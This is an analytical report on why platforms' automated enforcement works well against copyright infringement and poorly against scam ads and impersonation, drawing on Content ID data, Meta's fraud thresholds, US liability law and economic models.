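# Why automated enforcement is strong against copyright infringement and weak against fraud and impersonation

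## What the systems do and what US law asks of them

Companies that carry other people's material online, such as video sites, social networks and marketplaces, use automated systems to find and act on content that breaks the law or the company's own rules. These systems are among the most effective against copyright infringement and among the least effective against fraud. On Google's YouTube, copyright owners made more than 2.2 billion claims against users' videos in 2024, nearly all of them through software, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham revealed that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimated in an internal document of December 2024 that it showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. In many online scams, the scammer impersonates a bank, a government office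 or a famous person.

Neither figure measures enforcement strength, which means how much of a harm a system stops, how fast it does so, and how many wrong decisions it makes. A company that takes down 9 million of 10 million scam ads is doing better than one that takes down 20 million of 200 million, though its count is less than half as high. Outsiders don't know the total number of scam ads, and the company can only estimate it because its records leave out the scams its software missed. A company that checks its advertisers' identities before any ad runs may even report fewer removals, because fewer scams got in. Many of YouTube's claims also removed nothing. More than 90% of them in 2024 directed advertising income to the copyright owner instead, as Music In Africa's *YouTube pays $12b via Content ID, boosts music monetisation* reports.

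### Matching, classifying and deciding

YouTube's copyright software, Content ID, is a matching system that compares new uploads with a library of known works. Copyright owners supply their songs and films, and the software stores a compact digital fingerprint of each one. YouTube says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on tools for copyright owners.

A match establishes only that a recording appears in a video. It doesn't establish whether the uploader had a licence, whether the copying was fair use (the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism), or whether the person who supplied the recording owned it.

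A new scam has no stored original to match, so companies rely on classifiers, which are models that estimate the probability that something belongs to a category such as fraud. A classifier learns from past cases which signs tend to go with scams, perhaps a new account or a promise of guaranteed returns, and gives each new advertiser a score. Companies can detect impersonation partly by matching and partly with classifiers. They can store a celebrity's face and search for it, but this helps only the people whose faces they have stored.

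Both kinds of system produce false positives, where they act on legitimate items, and false negatives, where they let harmful items through. An imperfect classifier can't eliminate both, so the company has to pick a decision threshold, the estimated probability above which it acts.

An invented example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose a company has 100,000 advertisers, of whom 1,000 are fraudsters, and it tries one classifier at two thresholds. Precision is the share of banned advertisers who were fraudsters. Recall is the share of fraudsters that the company banned.

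| Threshold for a ban | Fraudsters banned | Honest advertisers banned | Fraudsters still advertising | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 5 | 800 | 98% | 20% |
| 50% | 700 | 200 | 300 | 78% | 70% |

The software is the same in both rows, and most of the gap between them comes from the threshold the company chose. An outsider who saw 800 fraudsters still advertising might wrongly conclude that fraud is hard to detect. According to documents that Horwitz and Tham obtained, 95% was Meta's own threshold for banning an advertiser, and the company charged suspected scammers below it higher rates.

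Suppose a wrong ban costs the company *C*, letting a fraudster run costs it *F*, and the classifier gives a probability *p* of fraud. Banning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C* and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pF*, so a ban is cheaper when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *F*). A threshold of 95% therefore makes sense for a company that loses nineteen times as much from a wrong ban as from a fraudster it leaves alone. (This is a simplification, since Meta also had the option of charging more.) *F* is the company's loss, and it includes the victim's loss only if somebody makes the company bear it, which is largely a matter of law.

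### Section 512 and Section 230

US law applies different rules to copyright infringement and to fraud and impersonation. Section 230 came first, in 1996. The year before, a New York court had held that Prodigy, an online bulletin board operator, could be liable for a user's alleged libel because it curated what users posted. The legal scholar Goodyear explains that such rulings made it safer for a service not to look at users' posts at all, and that Congress wrote Section 230 to undo this. Congress passed the copyright rule, Section 512, in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes it as a "grand bargain" between the industries that produce creative work and the internet companies.

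The table compares the part of Section 512 that covers hosting, from *Title 17—Copyrights* of the U.S. Code, with Section 230, from *Title 47—Telecommunications*.

| | Section 512(c) | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Services that store material for users | Any provider or user of an "interactive computer service" |
| Against what | Damages for users' copyright infringement; courts can still issue limited injunctions | Most civil claims that treat the service as the publisher of someone else's material |
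| Conditions | No knowledge of the infringement, or quick removal on learning of it; no direct financial benefit from infringement the service can control; a designated agent for complaints; a policy of terminating repeat infringers; no interference with standard technical measures | None that concern how the service handles complaints |
| Effect of a valid notice | The service must remove the material "expeditiously" or lose protection | None |
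| Duty to monitor | None | None |
| Good-faith removal | No liability, if the service also follows the counter-notice procedure | No liability for restricting material the service considers objectionable |
| Main exceptions | Not applicable: the section covers copyright only | Federal crimes, intellectual property, communications privacy, sex trafficking |

The copyright rules rely mainly on notices. An owner who finds an infringing copy sends the service a signed statement that identifies the work, locates the copy and gives contact details. The sender declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and affirms, under penalty of perjury, a right to act for the owner. The service takes the material down and tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice. The service then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant goes to court first. Anyone who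 knowingly misrepresents that something infringes owes damages to those they injure. Services still have an incentive to remove too much, because they lose little by over-removing in response to notices but can lose their defence if they remove too little.

Section 230 has no such tilt, and the case that settled this involved a kind of impersonation. Someone posted messages on America Online, then a large internet service, advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The messages gave the home telephone number of a man named Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He received death threats and sued the company, accusing it of unreasonable delay in removing the messages. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company even if it had notice that the messages were defamatory. Goodyear notes that courts have since applied the shield to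 many other claims, including fraud. On that reading, a platform can ignore repeated complaints about a scam and owe its victims nothing, or remove the scam at no legal risk, so its decision depends on its other interests.

Neither statute requires anyone to scan uploads, so the law alone does not easily explain Content ID. A service could keep its Section 512 protection with a complaints address, a policy on repeat infringers and enough staff to process notices. Even a service that fails Section 512's conditions is not automatically liable. The copyright owner still has to establish secondary liability, a company's legal responsibility for its users' wrongs. The Supreme Court made that harder in March 2026 in *Cox v. Sony*, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains.

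The gap between the two harms comes from a short exception to Section 230, whose immunity does not cover intellectual property claims. The exception includes trademark claims. Congress never passed an equivalent of Section 512 for trademarks, so the courts developed a rule, chiefly in *Tiffany v. eBay*, that a service must remove material once it knows of a specific infringement. A bank whose logo appears in a scam ad can therefore send a trademark notice that the platform risks liability by ignoring, while a customer who lost her savings to the ad has no notice to send that creates the same risk.

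Courts and regulators are disputing how far Section 230 reaches. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that the section is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* that the section's main value was getting bad cases thrown out early. In September the FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, asked for public comment on whether to update its rule on impersonation scams to address platforms' role in promoting them. The FTC argues in its notice that Section 230 protects passively hosting what others post but not recommending or promoting it. TechFreedom, a think tank, replies in *FTC’s Platform Liability Rule Violates Section 230* that all but one of the appeals court decisions on the point go the other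 way. The notice is an early step, and for now most scam victims face the older, broader reading of the section.

### What a violation costs

US law also sets a range of damages for copyright infringement. Under the provisions in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, an owner can choose these statutory damages instead of actual losses. The court awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work, regardless of the number of copies. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. The court may add attorney's fees. A record label with a large catalogue that proves infringement of 1,000 songs can ordinarily expect at least $750,000, and up to $150 million if the infringement was wilful.

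Most scam victims have no equivalent. They have to prove what they lost and find somebody to recover it from. Spier and Van Loo (2025) point out in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that many bad actors on platforms are judgment-proof, meaning that nobody can collect a court award against them. The platform could pay, but Section 230 makes it hard to hold liable.

Public enforcement fills only part of the gap. In 2021 the Supreme Court sharply limited the FTC's power to make defendants return money to consumers. The agency's 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government gave it another way to get consumers repaid, but only from the scammers. *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*, by the law firm Wiley, recounts that the agency had also proposed to cover people who supply impostors with the "means and instrumentalities" of fraud, such as a maker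 of fake tax-inspector badges, but declined to include this in the final rule.

### Four explanations

Legal liability is the most obvious possible explanation for the difference in enforcement. Companies would enforce where they could otherwise owe damages, and copyright owners can threaten them with damages while scam victims mostly can't. Spier and Van Loo argue that market incentives alone do not make platforms police bad actors well enough. If the liability explanation is right, enforcement against fraud should improve when a government makes companies pay for fraud, and the same company should try harder in the countries where it pays. Copyright enforcement should also weaken, at least eventually, now that *Cox* has reduced the threat of damages.

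Another possible explanation is complainant power, meaning the ability of those harmed to find the harm, complain, sue, lobby or withdraw business. A record label knows its own catalogue, employs lawyers and licenses music that the platform wants. Scam victims don't know one another, and they usually discover the harm after the money has gone. If this explanation is right, fake ads that use a film star's face should be taken down sooner than fake ads that use a dentist's, even where the law and the software are the same.

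Another factor is the revenue effect, the income a company gains or loses by enforcing a rule. Copyright claims on YouTube mostly leave the video up with ads on it, and Music In Africa reports that owners have been paid $12 billion this way. Banning scam advertisers means losing customers who bring Meta about $7 billion a year, by its own estimate. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the FTC's charge that advertising tools let companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk." If income drives enforcement, companies should be stricter with scams that earn them nothing than with scams run through paid ads, and their internal records should show that they weighed the lost sales.

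Technical difficulty could explain the gap without any bad motive. A song stays the same, and its owner gives the company a copy to match against. A fraudster rewrites an ad as soon as the company blocks it, and an honest investment ad can look a lot like a dishonest one. If difficulty is the main cause, every company in every country should do badly against fraud, and new legal pressure should mostly produce more false positives. Spier and Van Loo doubt that the obstacle is so large, since they think automated monitoring is feasible in many settings. The strongest evidence against this explanation would be a company that left scammers alone after its classifier had flagged them, because detection would have worked.

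Copyright alone can't separate the effects of the four factors, because all four favour enforcement there: owners can sue, they are organised, enforcement can earn money, and matching is comparatively easy. The factors also affect one another. The industries with the most power as complainants were parties to the bargain behind Section 512. Companies that had reason to fear copyright claims, or to profit from them, also had reason to spend heavily on matching, so some of its apparent technical ease results from that spending. Separating the effects requires cases in which one factor changes while the others stay roughly constant, and these cases are scattered across different kinds of evidence. When a country changes who pays for fraud, the scams and the software stay much the same at first, so a sudden improvement points to liability. The effect of revenue is harder to see from outside,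 and the best evidence on it comes from documents that companies did not mean to publish.

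## What economic theory predicts about enforcement effort

### When it pays to block a suspected fraudster

A company that cares only about profit will still block some fraudsters, because some of them cost it more than they bring in. A short calculation illustrates how sure the company must be that someone is a fraudster before blocking them. The numbers are invented, and the formula is not any company's own.

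Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster and *r* the revenue from keeping that advertiser. *G* is the extra loss from blocking a legitimate one, such as the cost of an appeal or a customer who never comes back. *H* is the cost to the company of keeping a fraudulent one, which includes damages, fines, refunds and the business of users who leave. Keeping the advertiser is worth *r* − *pH* on average. Blocking is worth −(1 − *p*)*G*, since it costs something extra only if the advertiser was honest. Blocking therefore pays when

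*p* > (*r* + *G*) / (*H* + *G*)

This is the rule from the previous section in more detail. A wrong ban costs *r* + *G*, and leaving a fraudster alone costs only *H* − *r*, because fraudsters pay for their ads too. With *r* at 100 and *G* at 850, the threshold depends on *H* like this:

| Cost to the company of keeping a fraudster (*H*) | Probability of fraud above which blocking pays |
|---|---|
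| Below 100 | Never |
| 150 | 95% |
| 300 | 83% |
| 1,050 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 25% |

When *H* is 150, the company loses 50 on every fraudster it keeps, but it still does better to keep an advertiser who is 94% likely to be a fraudster. When *H* is below 100, it keeps even an advertiser it knows is a fraudster. Raising *H* from 150 to 1,050 lowers the threshold for banning from 95% to 50%. With the invented classifier from the previous section, this more than triples the number of fraudsters banned.

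A pensioner's $20,000 loss to a fake investment ad adds nothing to *H* if she can't sue the company, no regulator fines it, and she keeps using the site.

Revenue affects blocking most when *H* is small. If *H* is 150 and revenue per advertiser rises from 100 to 150, the company stops blocking altogether. If *H* is 1,050, the same rise moves the blocking threshold only from 50% to 53%. The liability and revenue explanations are therefore hard to separate, because revenue matters mainly where liability is weak. A company that charges suspected scammers more, as Meta did, raises *r* for the advertisers it has most reason to ban.

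The calculation assumes that fraudsters don't react. In practice, some would give up if bans were more likely, which makes blocking more valuable, and others would open new accounts, which makes it less valuable. The calculation also assumes that the company has only two options.

### Why paying the owner is cheap

Copyright allows a third action, which is to leave the video up and pay the rights holder from the advertising revenue, as YouTube does with most Content ID claims. Now *p* is the probability that a video infringes, and the earlier numbers still apply, with *H* at 150.

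Suppose the company gives the owner half of the 100 in revenue, and the owner accepts this instead of suing. A mistaken claim now costs the company less goodwill, say 50 instead of 850, because the uploader loses the income but keeps the audience. Paying the owner is then worth 50 − (1 − *p*) × 50, or 50*p*, while leaving the video alone is worth 100 − 150*p*. Paying is better than leaving the video alone once *p* exceeds 50%. Blocking is better than leaving it alone only above 95%, and even then paying is better than blocking. The option to pay the owner therefore lowers the company's threshold for acting by as much as a sevenfold rise in *H* would. If the company would otherwise have given half the revenue to the uploader, redirecting that half costs it nothing and the threshold falls to 25%.

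The arrangement also gives owners a reason to supply the recordings that the matching software needs. But it costs the company little partly because uploaders bear the losses from mistakes. The copyright scholar João Quintais argued that leaving a video online creates an illusion that nobody's expression has suffered (reported in Tushnet, 2023, *27th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Symposium*). A large rights holder can take the income from a parody that needed no licence, and the parody's maker usually can't claim it first.

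A copyright owner can license a song to a platform, but no comparable bargain is possible with victims of fraud. When a fraudulent ad runs, nobody knows who its victims will be, and a victim's loss may be many times what the platform earned from the ad.

### Offenders who can't pay

The size of *H* depends largely on whether anybody can make the company pay. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models what happens when nobody can. In the model, users join a platform for free, and firms pay the platform for each interaction with a user, such as showing an ad. Some firms are harmful, and the platform can't tell which at the start. It can raise its price to drive harmful firms away, or pay to audit firms and remove the harmful ones it finds. The cost of auditing rises steeply with the share of harmful firms it catches.

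An example with invented numbers illustrates the result. Suppose an ad is worth 12 to a fraudster and 10 to an honest firm. The fraudster's ad harms a user 30% of the time and the honest firm's ad 2% of the time, and each harm costs the user 100. No firm pays damages. The platform charges 10, the most that honest firms will pay, because a higher price would drive them out and leave only the fraudsters. Each fraudster then brings in 10 and costs the platform nothing, so the platform spends nothing on auditing. Each fraudulent ad makes society 18 worse off on average, since the fraudster and the platform together gain 12 and users lose 30.

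Making the platform liable for less than a third of the harm changes nothing, because a 30% chance of paying 33 costs it about as much as the fraudster pays for the ad. Above that level, the platform starts to audit. By Hua and Spier's formula, the best level in this example is about 93 out of every 100 of harm. Each fraudster then costs the platform 18 after ad revenue, which equals the loss to society. If the platform had to pay the full 100, it would audit too much. This result depends on counting the fraudster's profit as a benefit to society, as Hua and Spier do for all harmful firms. If that profit is given no weight, the best level is the full harm.

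The result depends mainly on offenders being unable to pay. If courts could collect even 11 of every 100 in harm from the firms in this example, fraudsters would value the ads less than honest firms do. The platform would then earn more by setting a price that only honest firms accept, even if it faced no liability itself. Hua and Spier also assume that the platform can't charge a detected harmful firm a higher price. If it could, they note, it would have more reason to keep such firms, and the law would need to impose more liability to offset this.

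Enforcement effort also depends on what victims know and what they can refuse. In the basic model, users value the free service enough to stay despite the harm, and they don't choose which ads they see. Hua and Spier compare this with a shopping site, where buyers can decline each purchase. If buyers fully understand the risks and can see how well the site checks its sellers, they pay less on a dangerous site, so the site already loses money from bad sellers and liability adds no further incentive. Scam victims seem much closer to the basic model, since a scam works only on people who misjudge the risk. An actor whose face appears in a scam ad may not use the platform at all, and the platform loses nothing if the actor stays away.

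The same reasoning applies to copyright. People who upload pirated films usually can't pay for the damage either, and a film studio harmed by piracy might not be a user of the site. The model therefore predicts that platforms would also neglect copyright enforcement if they weren't liable.

### Complainants who can organise

The model in *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) suggests a possible motive for building Content ID, which Section 512 didn't require. In the model, a platform can filter uploads, and the rights holder searches for whatever gets through. When the rights holder finds a copy and sends a notice, the platform pays to process the notice and loses the video's revenue if it removes the video.

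Filtering saves a platform the cost of processing notices and loses revenue only on copies that the owner would have missed. Suppose a notice costs $10 to process and a video earns $20, ignoring the cost of the filter and its mistakes. If the owner finds 95% of copies, filtering out a copy saves $9.50 and forfeits $1 on average. If the owner finds only 10%, it saves $1 and forfeits $18. An owner who finds and reports most copies can therefore make filtering profitable even where the law only requires platforms to respond to complaints. Scam victims give platforms no such incentive, because their complaints usually come too late and have no legal force.

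The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why some groups press their interests effectively and others don't. When a group gets a law it wants, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to get it. Each member therefore weighs the effort and expense of acting against only their own share of the gain.

Suppose a law is worth $90 million to the people it protects and takes $1 million of lobbying to pass. If three record companies share the gain equally, each gets $30 million, and any one of them would pay for all the lobbying. If 900,000 future scam victims share it, each gets $100. None of them would pay $1 million, and it is hard to collect even $2 from each, because people who don't contribute benefit from the law anyway. Most of them also don't know yet that they will be victims. Olson concluded that small groups with large stakes organise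 more easily, and that large groups usually need an extra incentive, such as services that only members receive.

The history of the two American statutes fits this fairly well. Spier and Van Loo observe that the film industry and its allies, who had close ties to the White House and Congress, strongly influenced the copyright law of 1998. No comparable industry opposed the technology companies' lobbyists over Section 230. Political influence may not be the only explanation, because the copyright law also drew on a federal inquiry that received over 1,500 pages of comments, though such inquiries favour groups with staff to respond to them.

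Olson's argument depends on how a loss is spread, and a law can change that. If banks had to refund scam victims, losses now spread across thousands of strangers would fall on a few large companies. Those companies could afford lawyers and lobbyists, and they would have a reason to press the platforms to act against scams.

### Why better software may not pay

In the threshold calculation, a company whose *H* is below its *r* gains nothing from a better classifier, because it would keep a fraudster even if it were certain of the fraud.

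Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021), in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, find a less obvious reason for a platform to tolerate inaccurate moderation software. They model a social network whose users range from mild to extreme. Extreme users gain the most from posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform sets a limit on how extreme posts can be, but its software misses some posts that exceed the limit and deletes some that don't.

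In this model, an ad-funded platform earns in proportion to its number of users. If its moderation software were perfect, users whose posts cross the platform's line would leave, because they would know that all their posts would be removed. With slightly worse software, some of their posts survive and some of these users stay, while few mild users leave in response. The platform gains users and revenue, so it may choose imperfect software even when perfect software is free. A platform that charges subscriptions always prefers perfect software, because it can raise its fee when the service improves.

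The result holds only when users don't much mind having a post removed. If they mind a lot, wrongful deletions drive away too many mild users, and the ad-funded platform wants perfect software as well. The model also concerns offensive opinions, not fraud. Scam advertisers pay the platform directly, which gives it a stronger reason to miss some of them, but unlike ordinary extremists, they also take money from its users. Liu and colleagues compared the written policies of 103 social networks and found that ad-funded ones tended to have less restrictive rules, but the comparison did not measure the accuracy of their software. The model shows that a platform could have a motive to keep its software imperfect, but other evidence is needed to show that any company has acted on it.

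### Does liability make platforms remove too much?

If low liability causes weak enforcement, the obvious remedy is more liability. Spier and Van Loo favour it, especially when the victims don't use the platform themselves. But David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argue that liability leads platforms to remove lawful material and burdens small services most.

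*An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) gives the best formal account of over-removal. In the model, a platform knows only the probability that an item is harmful. It earns revenue from hosting the item, but that revenue is less than the item's benefit to society. Under strict liability, the platform pays for all the harm whether or not it was careful.

Suppose an item earns the platform 10, benefits society by 25 in total, and causes 100 in damage if it is harmful. A platform that pays for the damage removes the item once the probability of harm passes 10%, but society is better off keeping it until that probability reaches 25%. The platform therefore removes items with a 10% to 25% chance of harm, even though they do more good than harm on average.

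Grimmelmann and Zhang then let the platform pay to find out whether an item is harmful. With an investigation cost of 5, their formulas give these ranges:

| | Leave up without checking | Investigate | Remove without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform with full immunity | Everything profitable | Nothing | Nothing profitable |
| Platform under strict liability | Below 5.6% | 5.6% to 50% | Above 50% |
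| Best for society | Below 6.7% | 6.7% to 80% | Above 80% |

In this model, a liable platform checks many of the doubtful items, while an immune platform checks none. But the liable platform does not check items between 50% and 80% that are still worth checking. Immunity can also cause mistakes in both directions, since an immune platform keeps profitable harmful items and drops unprofitable items that people value.

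Strict liability causes over-removal only when a platform can't tell good items from bad without cost and doesn't collect all the benefits of the good ones. Grimmelmann and Zhang show that strict liability works perfectly if either condition is absent. Platforms clearly can't identify bad ads without cost, but the uncollected benefit is probably smaller for an ad than for a political post, because an honest advertiser pays to be seen and most people who post don't. If so, liability for scam ads should cause less over-removal than liability for ordinary users' posts.

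The critics have some evidence from copyright. Grimmelmann and Zhang cite a 2005 study that found the copyright claim questionable in about a third of takedown notices. They also cite a survey of 1,296 people about hypothetical takedowns, in which only 34% said they would challenge one they thought was wrong. According to Tushnet's notes, Grimmelmann told the symposium that liability after notice becomes strict liability when false notices cost nothing, because victims then send notices about everything.

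Copyright filters can block more original uploads than infringing ones. De Chiara and colleagues assume that a stricter filter catches more infringing uploads but also blocks more original ones. If a filter blocks 90% of infringing uploads and 18% of original ones, and 50 of every 1,000 uploads infringe, it will correctly block 45 uploads and wrongly block 171. They conclude that making only the platform liable may backfire. They propose also fining rights holders for inaccurate notices, with larger fines when the potential damages are larger, so that rights holders consider fair use before complaining.

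Spier and Van Loo accept that badly designed liability leads platforms to remove too much. They would reduce damages by the benefit that the material brings to other people. In their example, an item does 40 of harm and gives users 15 of benefit. The platform should remove the item if it earns the platform 10, and keep it if it earns 30. With damages of 40, the platform would remove it either way. Damages of 25, the harm minus the users' benefit, lead to the right choice in both cases. But a court would have difficulty estimating that benefit for material that nobody buys or sells.

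Their other suggestions are easier to apply. A negligence rule makes a platform pay only if it took too little care, and a right of appeal protects people the platform removes by mistake. But Grimmelmann and Zhang find that a negligence rule can cause over-removal too. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims. Spier and Van Loo cite estimates that injured people typically receive less than half of what defendants pay.

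Part of the worry about small services is fixed costs. Tushnet works with the Archive of Our Own, a volunteer-run fan fiction site that had about two billion page views a month on a budget of well under $1 million. She argues that European lawmakers wrote rules for YouTube and Facebook and applied them to sites that operate nothing like those two. Her examples concern duties to count users and hear appeals, not damages, but a small site would also have trouble paying for lawyers. Exempting newcomers may not solve the problem. *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) finds that rules aimed only at established platforms can deter new ones from entering.

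Spier and Van Loo reply that when liability grew in American industry between 1967 and 1980, the number of small corporations rose by roughly 20%. This is weaker support than it looks, because the economists who found the rise attributed it to companies escaping liability by leaving dangerous work to small firms that couldn't pay damages, which is the problem platform liability is meant to solve. Spier and Van Loo have better evidence on innovation. In one study they cite, manufacturers spent more on research as liability rose from low to moderate levels, and less only when it became very high.

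Weak liability can also hurt responsible services. In Ford's (2018) model of copyright safe harbours, very low liability favours platforms that carry infringing material over those that don't. When the risk of liability rises, a platform with only legitimate, high-value material can survive alongside one that mixes infringing and low-value material. The same could happen with scams if a site that screens its advertisers carefully loses business to one that doesn't.

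Much of the disagreement depends on how much checking costs. If an investigation in the earlier example cost 1 instead of 5, a liable platform would investigate every item with a probability of harm between about 1% and 90%, so it would miss less harmful material and wrongly remove less harmless material. A platform immune from liability wouldn't investigate even at that price. Advertisers are relatively cheap to check, because one identity check can cover every ad that a company buys.

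## What the companies' published figures show

YouTube had a more pressing reason to build Content ID than the cost of processing notices. In 2007 the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over users' uploads, and record labels threatened to sue too, according to *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026). YouTube launched Content ID that year. It had already licensed fingerprinting software from Audible Magic in 2006, according to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), so the Viacom suit alone can't have started the project. Still, the timing suggests that the threat of damages mattered. YouTube could plead Section 512 in its defence, but it couldn't be sure a court would accept it.

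YouTube says it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing and running all its copyright tools, including ones simpler than Content ID.

### How Content ID handles a video

1. The copyright owner gives YouTube a reference file, which is a copy of the song or film. The owner also states where it holds the rights and what should happen when the software finds a match. YouTube doesn't ask when the copyright expires, so owners are responsible for updating the entry when it does.
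2. The software turns the file into a fingerprint. Echoprint, an open-source program that does a similar job for music, finds the beats in a recording and stores the gaps between them as short codes. A copy with worse sound or some added noise can keep the same gaps and still match.
3. The software compares every upload with the stored fingerprints. It looks first for the same recording and then, if it finds none, for the same melody, which can catch a cover version. One upload can draw several claims, because a record label may own the recording while a music publisher owns the song.
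4. YouTube applies the owner's choice, which can differ by country. The owner can block the video, leave it up and track its use, or take the advertising income. Taking the income is the most common choice for music, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*.

YouTube warns uploaders of a match during upload, so they can cut the music out before they publish. An uploader can dispute a claim, and the claimant then has 30 days to release or reinstate it. If the claimant doesn't answer, the claim lapses. An uploader who loses the dispute can appeal, which gives the claimant seven days to release the claim or file a formal removal request. A successful request takes the video down and puts a copyright strike on the channel, and YouTube closes channels that collect too many strikes. The uploader can still send a counter-notice under Section 512.

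YouTube holds the advertising income until the dispute is over. It says it isn't in a position to know who owns a work or whether the uploader has a licence, so it doesn't decide who is right. The company that made the claim decides first whether the claim was a mistake.

### Claims and disputes in 2025

YouTube's Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. These claims made up 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site, and people made very few of them by hand. Copyright owners took the advertising income in over 90% of cases. YouTube had paid them $12 billion through Content ID by the end of 2024.

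Few owners can use the system. YouTube had approved 7,626 rights holders, and 4,454 of them made claims in 2025, averaging about 560,000 each. Another 295,531 used the public web form, where an owner has to find each copy and ask YouTube to remove it.

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of their appeals. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the owner must sue or let the video return, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

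### Why few disputes don't prove accuracy

When YouTube published its first copyright report, it pointed out that under 1% of Content ID claims in the first half of 2021 were disputed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied that the number is low mainly because people are afraid to object. A creator who disputes a claim risks a formal removal request, which brings a strike, and a creator with enough strikes loses the channel. Most people who make videos for a living can't risk that, and they have no comparable site to move to. EFF describes a music reviewer who accepts every claim, and loses most or all of the direct income from the videos, to avoid months of fighting.

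YouTube says disputes are rare but give uploaders "real recourse" when they happen, a position it repeated in its report on the second half of 2023. It can point to the high success rate of disputes and to the rule that a Content ID claim brings no strike by itself. In September 2022 it also sped up the process by cutting the time claimants have to answer an appeal from 30 days to seven and by letting some uploaders whose videos had been blocked appeal without disputing the claim first.

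EFF's argument is stronger, at least on what the dispute rate can prove. YouTube's rules allow a claimant to file a removal request at any point, so uploaders have some reason to fear a strike. YouTube's figures for late 2023 also suggest that many people give up early. About 94% of uploaders who lost a dispute didn't appeal, although 54% of appeals succeeded. Some of those who gave up presumably had weak cases, so fewer than 54% of them would have won an appeal, but some very likely would have.

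A rough calculation illustrates how much depends on uploaders' willingness to dispute claims. Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes in 2025. Suppose each win meant the claim was wrong, and wrong claims that nobody disputed went uncorrected.

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute | Wrong claims in 2025 | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.7 million | 0.3% |
| 34% | 25 million | 1% |
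| 5% | 173 million | 7% |

The 34% comes from the survey about hypothetical takedowns that Grimmelmann and Zhang cite, and nobody knows the real share. The first assumption is also doubtful, since an uploader wins if the claimant doesn't answer. In one small study that Arnórsson and colleagues cite, 21 of 29 disputes ended that way. A claimant who didn't answer may have known the claim was bad, or may have decided a video with few views wasn't worth the trouble.

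### A test that doesn't rely on disputes

In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by uploading several thousand private videos containing music whose legal status they knew. Content ID failed to claim about 45% of the videos it should have claimed, and it claimed about 45% of those it should have left alone.

The draft by Arnórsson and colleagues, which reports the same project in more detail, helps explain why such advanced software did so badly. The researchers uploaded 4,000 30-second excerpts from commercial recordings. When Content ID claimed an excerpt, it named the right work 98% of the time. In most of the failures it made no claim at all, and the researchers think this is more likely due to gaps in the reference library than to poor matching. The owners may never have supplied a reference file, or may not have wanted to enforce their rights.

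The wrongful claims came from 790 recordings of old classical music. The compositions were out of copyright, and the performances carried free licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. The software usually recognised the composition but attributed the performance to somebody else. It might, for instance, mistake a 1960s performance of a Bach suite for another artist's 2010 recording. *Out of Tune?* blames the claims on "copyright trolls", while the later draft puts more weight on incomplete or unverified ownership data.

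Neither 45% figure is an error rate for YouTube as a whole. The researchers chose free classical recordings because any claim on them would be wrong, but these are a small part of what people upload. The commercial sample included many obscure tracks, which owners are less likely to register.

The difference between owners matters more for explaining enforcement. Content ID claimed about 90% of the recordings from the three major record companies and their subsidiaries, but only about half of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for each recording's popularity. The software was the same for every owner, so neither matching technology nor Section 512 explains the gap. The gap fits the complainant power explanation, because large companies have direct access to Content ID and the staff to run it, while small labels often have to pay an intermediary. But the researchers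 couldn't tell how many small labels YouTube had kept out and how many had decided that claims weren't worth making.

### Restricted tools and the open web form

YouTube says it limits access to powerful copyright tools because they attract abuse. Its figures for the second half of 2023 compare the open web form with two restricted tools. One is the Copyright Match Tool, which looks for copies of a creator's own videos, and the other is a version of the web form for large rights holders.

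| | Open web form | Copyright Match Tool | Enterprise web form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that led to removal | 86.3% | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Requests that YouTube judged abusive | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests that were invalid for other reasons | 6.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Removals that drew a counter-notice | 7.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

In 2025, YouTube again judged more than 6% of web form requests abusive, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. Uploaders sent counter-notices against 9.9% of web form removals.

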